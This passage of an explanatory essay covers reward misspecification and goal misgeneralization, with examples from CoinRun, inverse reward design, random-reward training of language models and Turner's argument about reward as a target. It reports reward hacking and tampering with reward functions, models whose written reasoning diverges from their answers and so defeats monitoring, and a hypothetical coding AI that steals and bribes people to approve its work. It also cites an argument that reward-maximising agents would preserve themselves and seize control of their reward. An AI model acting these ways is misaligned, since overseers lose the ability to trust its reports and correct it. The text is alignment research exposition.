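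They propose instead that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If n of 16 answers are right, the rewards for those n answers, each minus the group average, add up to n(16 − n)/16 with correct rewards and to 0 on average with coin flips. The loss is therefore 4 if 8 answers are right, but only 1.75 if 14 are. The random fluctuations in the total are also smaller with 14 right, which fits the smoother training they saw in stronger models.

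However, the formula gives the same loss of 1.75 if only 2 answers are right, so it doesn't predict a smaller loss for strong models in general. A smaller loss is also still a loss, so the argument may explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but something else has to explain why the model improves.

Chen and colleagues found improvement outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps in a run without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. They conclude that memorised questions don't account for the effect. But they also report that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so these results don't rule out memorisation.

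### Gains on newly generated problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. The version from the end of general pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next version, which had also learned from a small amount of more carefully selected text, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points.

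The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Recall of specific answers is therefore unlikely to explain every gain, but random rewards also do not reliably improve a model.

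In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the weaker (2.5%) and stronger (13.5%) versions on the same stored answers with the same coin flips. On answers written by the stronger version, the stronger one gained 13.7 points on average and the weaker one 2.9. On answers written by the weaker version, the stronger one gained 4.5 and the weaker one 0.6. The same number of right answers happened to be rewarded for both versions, so that number can't explain the difference in their gains.

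When random tokens replaced the questions but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, one version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never went above 23%. There was no problem to solve in either case, so the model can't have learned from solving one. The instruction probably prompted a way of answering that training sometimes strengthened by chance.

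More than one of these three explanations may be right. Researchers still disagree about how much of Qwen's gain came from memory and how much from better habits, and about whether clipping matters. Gupta and Joshi also treat the question as open. But in all three explanations, the model already had the ability to solve the problems, and the reward carried no information about which answers were right.

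### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

The coin flips did worse than correct rewards. A different question is whether a wrong reward can do better than the true one, with the same agent and the same amount of training. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg studied this as the optimal reward problem. The designer has a particular agent and looks for the reward R that maximises

J(policy that the agent learns from R)

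where J is the expected true return. An agent that always finds the best policy can't do better than it does with the true reward. A limited agent sometimes can. As *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes the idea, an agent with limited reasoning may do a task badly if it tries to maximise the task's own reward, while another reward lets it learn the task. The same can be true of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

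Suppose a delivery robot can take a two-step route along the edge of a stairwell or a four-step route around it. It gets 10 points for delivering, loses 1 for each step, and loses another 20 if it falls, which ends the run. Rewards are not discounted. To keep the robot exploring, its program makes it move sideways at random on one step in ten, but its planner doesn't account for this. A sideways move at the edge causes a fall, while on the long route it only wastes a step.

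The planner values the edge route at 10 − 2 = 8 and the long route at 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot takes the edge. It completes the route with probability 0.9² = 0.81, falls on the first step with probability 0.1 and falls on the second with probability 0.09. Its expected true return is

0.81 × 8 + 0.1 × (−21) + 0.09 × (−22) = 2.4

If the designer adds a penalty of 1.5 for each step along the edge, the planner values that route at only 5 and chooses the long one. The long route takes 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 steps on average, so the expected true return is about 5.6. If an engineer later removes the random moves, the penalty becomes harmful.

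| Robot | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random on one step in ten | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Never moves at random | 8 | 6 |

The penalised reward fails the best-policy criterion, because the best policy for the task is to walk along the edge without stumbling. It passes the result criterion only for the robot that stumbles.

Finding such a reward takes work. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* mentions later research by Sorg and colleagues on improving the reward step by step with gradients and on whether an agent should use its computing time to find a better reward or to plan its next action.

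### Can a reward that works be misspecified?

Someone might object that a reward is only a means of getting good behaviour, so it makes no sense to call a reward misspecified if it produces better results than the true reward. This objection has some force for the stumbling robot, because a designer stuck with that robot should use the penalty.

But "better results" means a higher true return. We can say that the penalty works only because we also have the unpenalised reward, which expresses what we want. If the penalised reward stated the task correctly, 6 would be a better outcome than 8 for the robot that never stumbles.

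Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are random and nobody uses correctness to guide the training, changing which answers count as right does not change the distribution of training runs. Suppose one designer wants right answers and a second wants wrong ones, perhaps to build a set of common mistakes. The same coin-flip training that raised the first designer's true return from 49.4% to 70.8% would lower the second's from 50.6% to 29.2%. The observed reward would be identical in both cases, so the first designer's gain can't show that this reward expresses what that designer wants.

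A reward can do two separate jobs. As a statement of what the designer wants, it should rank the right policies highest, whichever agent learns from it. The ranking and best-policy criteria test this. As a training tool, it should lead a particular agent to a good policy, which the result criterion tests. Whether the agent then pursues the reward as its own goal is a further question. A reward can do one job well and the other badly. Adding 100 to every reward in an endless task makes the reward a bad training tool, even though it still states correctly what the designer wants. The stairwell penalty misstates what the designer wants but trains one robot well.

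A designer can train with one reward and evaluate with the other, but risks forgetting which is which. If the engineer who removes the robot's random moves has only the penalised reward, the new robot scores 6 out of a possible 6, and the engineer can't tell from that score that it could have earned 8.

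## Good behaviour in training, bad behaviour in a new environment

The stairwell penalty became harmful when an engineer changed the robot. An agent that behaved perfectly in training can also fail when its environment changes. Sometimes the reward is wrong for a situation that never came up in training, and sometimes the reward is right but the agent has learned to pursue something else. These two failures can look the same from outside, but they need different fixes.

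### A reward that leaves out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* gives an example in which the reward is misspecified. Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to drive to a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training map has only dirt and grass, and she doesn't consider other terrain. The robot later has to cross a map that also contains lava.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each step and another −2 for each grass square, with no discounting. On the training map, the robot can reach the target in three steps, two of them on grass, or in five steps on dirt. The grass route has a return of 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 and the dirt route has a return of 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot goes round the grass, as Alice wants.

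On the new map, the short route takes three steps, one of them on lava, and the long route takes five steps on dirt. Alice's reward has no entry for lava, so it gives the short route a return of 7 and the long route a return of 5. A robot that plans with this reward crosses the lava. If the true reward subtracts another 20 for the lava step, the short route's true return is −13.

Alice's reward meets all three criteria on the training map, because the observed and true returns agree there for every policy, but it meets none of them on the new map.

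### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about the true reward. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The robot can then reason backwards:

1. It lists candidate true rewards and gives each a starting probability.
2. For each reward that Alice could have written, it works out how it would behave on the training map.
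3. It scores that behaviour with each candidate. The better the score, the more likely it is that Alice would have written that reward if the candidate were true.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to update the candidates' probabilities, given the reward that Alice actually wrote.

The third step uses the formula

P(written reward, if the candidate is true) ∝ exp(β × J)

where J is the return, under the candidate, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is.

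For example, suppose that Alice could have written her reward with or without the penalty for grass, and that β = 1. If grass is bad, including the penalty leads to a true return of 5 and omitting it leads to 3, so the probability that she includes it is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88. If grass is harmless, the returns are 5 and 7, and the probability is only 0.12. A robot that initially considers both cases equally likely will, after seeing the penalty, assign a probability of 0.88 to grass being bad.

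The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward. No route on the training map touches lava, so her reward leads to the same true return whether the true reward for lava is −20, 0 or +20. She was therefore equally likely to write it in all three cases.

Without dividing by e⁵ + e³, a candidate that adds 100 to the return of every route would seem far more likely than one that doesn't, although the same route is best under both. Alice usually has too many possible rewards to compute this sum exactly, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

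### Caution where the candidates disagree

Uncertainty about lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. The table gives each route's return under three equally likely candidates.

| True effect of lava | Short route, across lava | Long route, on dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20 | −13 | 5 |
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Earns 20 | 27 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |
| Worst case | −13 | 5 |

A robot that maximises its average return still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

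This kind of caution is sensitive to constants that would otherwise make no difference. If we add 30 to both returns in the first row, the long route still scores 18 higher under that candidate. But the worst case is now 7 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the robot crosses the lava. We can fix this by subtracting a reference from each return, such as the return of the robot's route on the training map. The added 30 then cancels, because it raises the return and the reference by the same amount.

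The experiments tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward had never been tested on it. In another version, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally might head for the lava. The cautious robot allowed for a reward based on either sensor, since both would have worked in training, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

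The cautious robot also avoided lava when it received only 50 numbers describing each square and the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot was more likely to enter lava because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to reason from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted.

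A robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest it could ask the designer about such cases. The method also requires the list of candidates to include something close to the true reward.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a failure that occurs even when the reward is right. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the run. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

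The agent learned to reach the coin reliably across computer-generated levels. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had some influence on its behaviour, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The reward for the coin was the same throughout.

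Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They formally distinguish this from an agent simply getting stuck by comparing how well a run fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a policy that had memorised one route, and wandered when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07.

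It is harder to say exactly which goal the CoinRun agent learned, because two parts of it apparently learned different things. The actor, which chooses actions, seems to have learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, seems to have learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times.

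An agent can also learn to pursue something as a goal when it was only a means of getting reward in training. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

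### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept pursuing the wrong goal even though it could observe its own rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from run to run. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

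The experimenters then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, so it was penalised repeatedly and did worse than it would have by moving at random.

"Follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" both produced high rewards in training. When two policies do this, chance and the agent's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Inductive biases are the tendencies of its network and training algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others.

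More varied training can separate the two goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased them and shields protected them. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps rarely saw the grid without monsters, and in longer runs they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem. It is hard to know in advance which kinds of variety matter.

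Another remedy is to keep every policy that fits the training data and ask a person what to do when the policies disagree. This applies the idea behind inverse reward design to policies instead of rewards. It has the same drawback, since an agent that acts only when all the policies agree may rarely act.

A third approach is to change how training weighs rare cases. If the coin is at the end in 98% of levels, an agent that always runs there has an average return of at least 9.8 out of 10, so training that gets close to the best average may leave the habit in place. But the agent's regret can be 10 in a level where it misses the coin, so training that minimises the largest regret across levels can't leave it in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not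 when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires. They also need training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

### Scoring the new behaviour with the original reward

When an agent acts competently in a new environment but earns a low true return, we can tell the lava failure from the coin failure by calculating what its behaviour there would earn under the original reward.

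If the observed return is close to the highest possible, the agent is doing what the reward favours, so the reward is at fault. Better training on the same reward wouldn't reliably help, because even a perfect learner could end up with this policy. If the observed return is low, some other policy would earn much more under the same reward, so the agent has failed to learn the behaviour that the reward favours.

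| Case | Observed return in the new environment | True return | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses lava | High | Low | The reward |
| CoinRun agent misses the coin | Low | Low | What the agent learned |
| Agent follows the wrong bot | Negative | Negative | What the agent learned |

Langosco and colleagues describe this difference in a footnote, and Richard Ngo (2022) builds a classification on it in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. Many researchers call the first kind of failure outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

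A low observed return doesn't prove that the reward is correct. If Alice's robot had learned to drive to the right-hand edge of the map, it might cross the lava and miss the target. Its observed return would be low, even though her reward would still not account for lava.

The coin's reward, by contrast, matches the true reward in every level, including the new ones, so there is no reward shift. Training on the true reward would therefore have produced the same agent, and the coin's reward is not misspecified under any of the three criteria.

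The lava example is less clear if the robot learns a fixed policy instead of planning on the new map. A lava penalty in the reward would then have made no difference, because it would never have applied in training. Whether the robot crossed the lava would depend on how its policy responded to unfamiliar squares. If it did cross, the observed return would be high and the true return low, so by the test, the reward would still be at fault. The test can therefore correctly identify a fault in the reward without showing that a better reward would have prevented the behaviour.

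### When the original reward has no clear meaning

Ngo also objects that the test requires us to apply the original reward in the new environment, and there may be several reasonable ways to do so if the environment has changed a lot.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Every reward in training was consistent with both a reward for reaching lines and a reward for reaching yellow things. The agent was pursuing the wrong goal only if the reward was for lines.

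The problem is worse when people supply the reward. Shah and colleagues imagine a capable AI system that writes changes to software. Programmers reward it by clicking "merge" when a change is useful, and in training they always judge correctly. Later the system steals money and bribes people to click "merge" on worthless changes. The training data are consistent with a reward for the click and with a reward for the programmers' honest judgement that a change is useful. If the reward was for the click, the system's observed return is high and the reward was misspecified. If it was for the honest judgement, the observed return is low and the system has learned the wrong goal.

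Ngo therefore suggests asking what caused the behaviour. If correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, the rewards are the main cause. If many rewards would have had to change, because the agent had a strong tendency to learn the wrong goal, its inductive biases are the main cause. This approach avoids extending the reward to new situations, but it doesn't give a sharp boundary, since rewards and inductive biases both affect everything the agent learns.

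*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues instead that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. This view has some merit, because the designer chooses the training environment as well as the reward, and in CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels fixed most of the problem. But it seems clearer to say that the designer chose the wrong levels than the wrong reward, because there was no error in the reward for the coin.

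### Language models that always choose A

Experimenters can tell the two failures apart in language models if they control both the reward and the test. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, then used GRPO to train some models on questions where the right answer was always option A and others on questions where its position varied.

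In training, the right answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every training question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. On new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. It got 67% right when it had instead been trained with the right answer in varied positions. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems even when A was always right in training.

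The answer key is still right when the options move, so the observed return falls along with the true return. By this test, the fault is clearly in what the model learned.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, the written reasoning contained the right number but the model chose a wrong option, usually A. A language model judge put the figure at 66%. The exact rate is uncertain because the two measures differ so much, but both were much lower or close to zero in models trained with varied answer positions.

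The habit also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This result comes from a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was responding to position, not content. After 200 more training steps with varied positions, some models recovered on mathematics but kept choosing A in other subjects.

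A misspecified reward can produce a similar split between reasoning and answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) paired true rewards with misspecified ones that favoured other behaviour, using three models and three tasks. As the models learned to exploit the misspecified rewards, they kept reasoning about the intended task while their outputs violated it.

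Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell which failure has occurred, because in both experiments the reasoning can follow the task while the answer follows something else. Scoring the outputs with the original reward distinguishes the two failures, since the outputs score well under the misspecified rewards but badly under Mishra and colleagues' answer key.

The 2026 paper on monitorability also describes a method for making the reasoning more informative. The method collects outputs with a range of rewards, has a language model describe what the reward seems to favour, and adds that description to the input during training. The models then reasoned explicitly about the misspecified reward, and monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require knowing the true reward beforehand, but someone still has to compare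 the description with what the designer wanted.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

So far we have judged agents by their behaviour. A separate dispute is whether reward is an agent's objective at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that in general it isn't. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being what he calls a reward optimiser, which is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

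In policy gradient training, reward changes the agent so that some actions become more likely in some situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot hasn't been choosing actions in order to get the button pressed, so training has no such motive to strengthen.

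Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward, so selecting for agents that get high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that seek it. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agent fits this argument well, since running right always accompanied the reward in training.

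Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that never tries tampering with its reward may never learn to value tampering.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach. Steve Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may coincide early in training, so an agent could come to care about the task then and later avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden found that less plausible if reward always differs slightly from the task. With human feedback, for example, an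 agent can almost always earn a little more reward by predicting what the person will rate highly.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the best strategy for maximising reward, if feasible, is for an agent to preserve itself and take control of the reward. This result concerns the policy with the highest observed return and doesn't settle whether training finds that policy, which is the point Turner disputes. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports another objection, from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has since added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

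Turner later argued that language models that cheat on programming tests don't refute his view, because "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, but it need not care about the reward itself, whereas a model that rewrote its own reward function might. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

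This is a fair reply, but cheating on tests isn't evidence for Turner's view either, because a model that sought reward would cheat too. The rarity of tampering is better evidence, although a model might leave its reward function alone because it never thought of changing it. Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that agents wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't reinforce thoughts about it. But language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

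### Whose objective is misspecified?

If Turner is right, "misspecified objective" is ambiguous. It can mean that the reward doesn't match the designer's task, or that the agent pursues something the designer doesn't want. In CoinRun, the reward matches the task, but the agent pursues something else.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on agents that learn objectives of their own, replied to Turner that one can call a reward function an objective and still accept that it affects the agent only by reinforcing some of its computations. But whether capable agents come to seek reward still matters in practice. If they do, they will look for every place where the observed reward is too high; if they don't, the same error may do no harm until an agent happens to come across it.

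Whichever side is right, the ranking and best-policy criteria still test whether a reward states the task correctly. Turner objects to relying on a reward to state the task at all. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises his case against the common plan of expressing what we want very precisely in a training objective, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step involves either an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The examples so far support a limited version of his argument. The stumbling robot did better with a reward that misstated its task, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.
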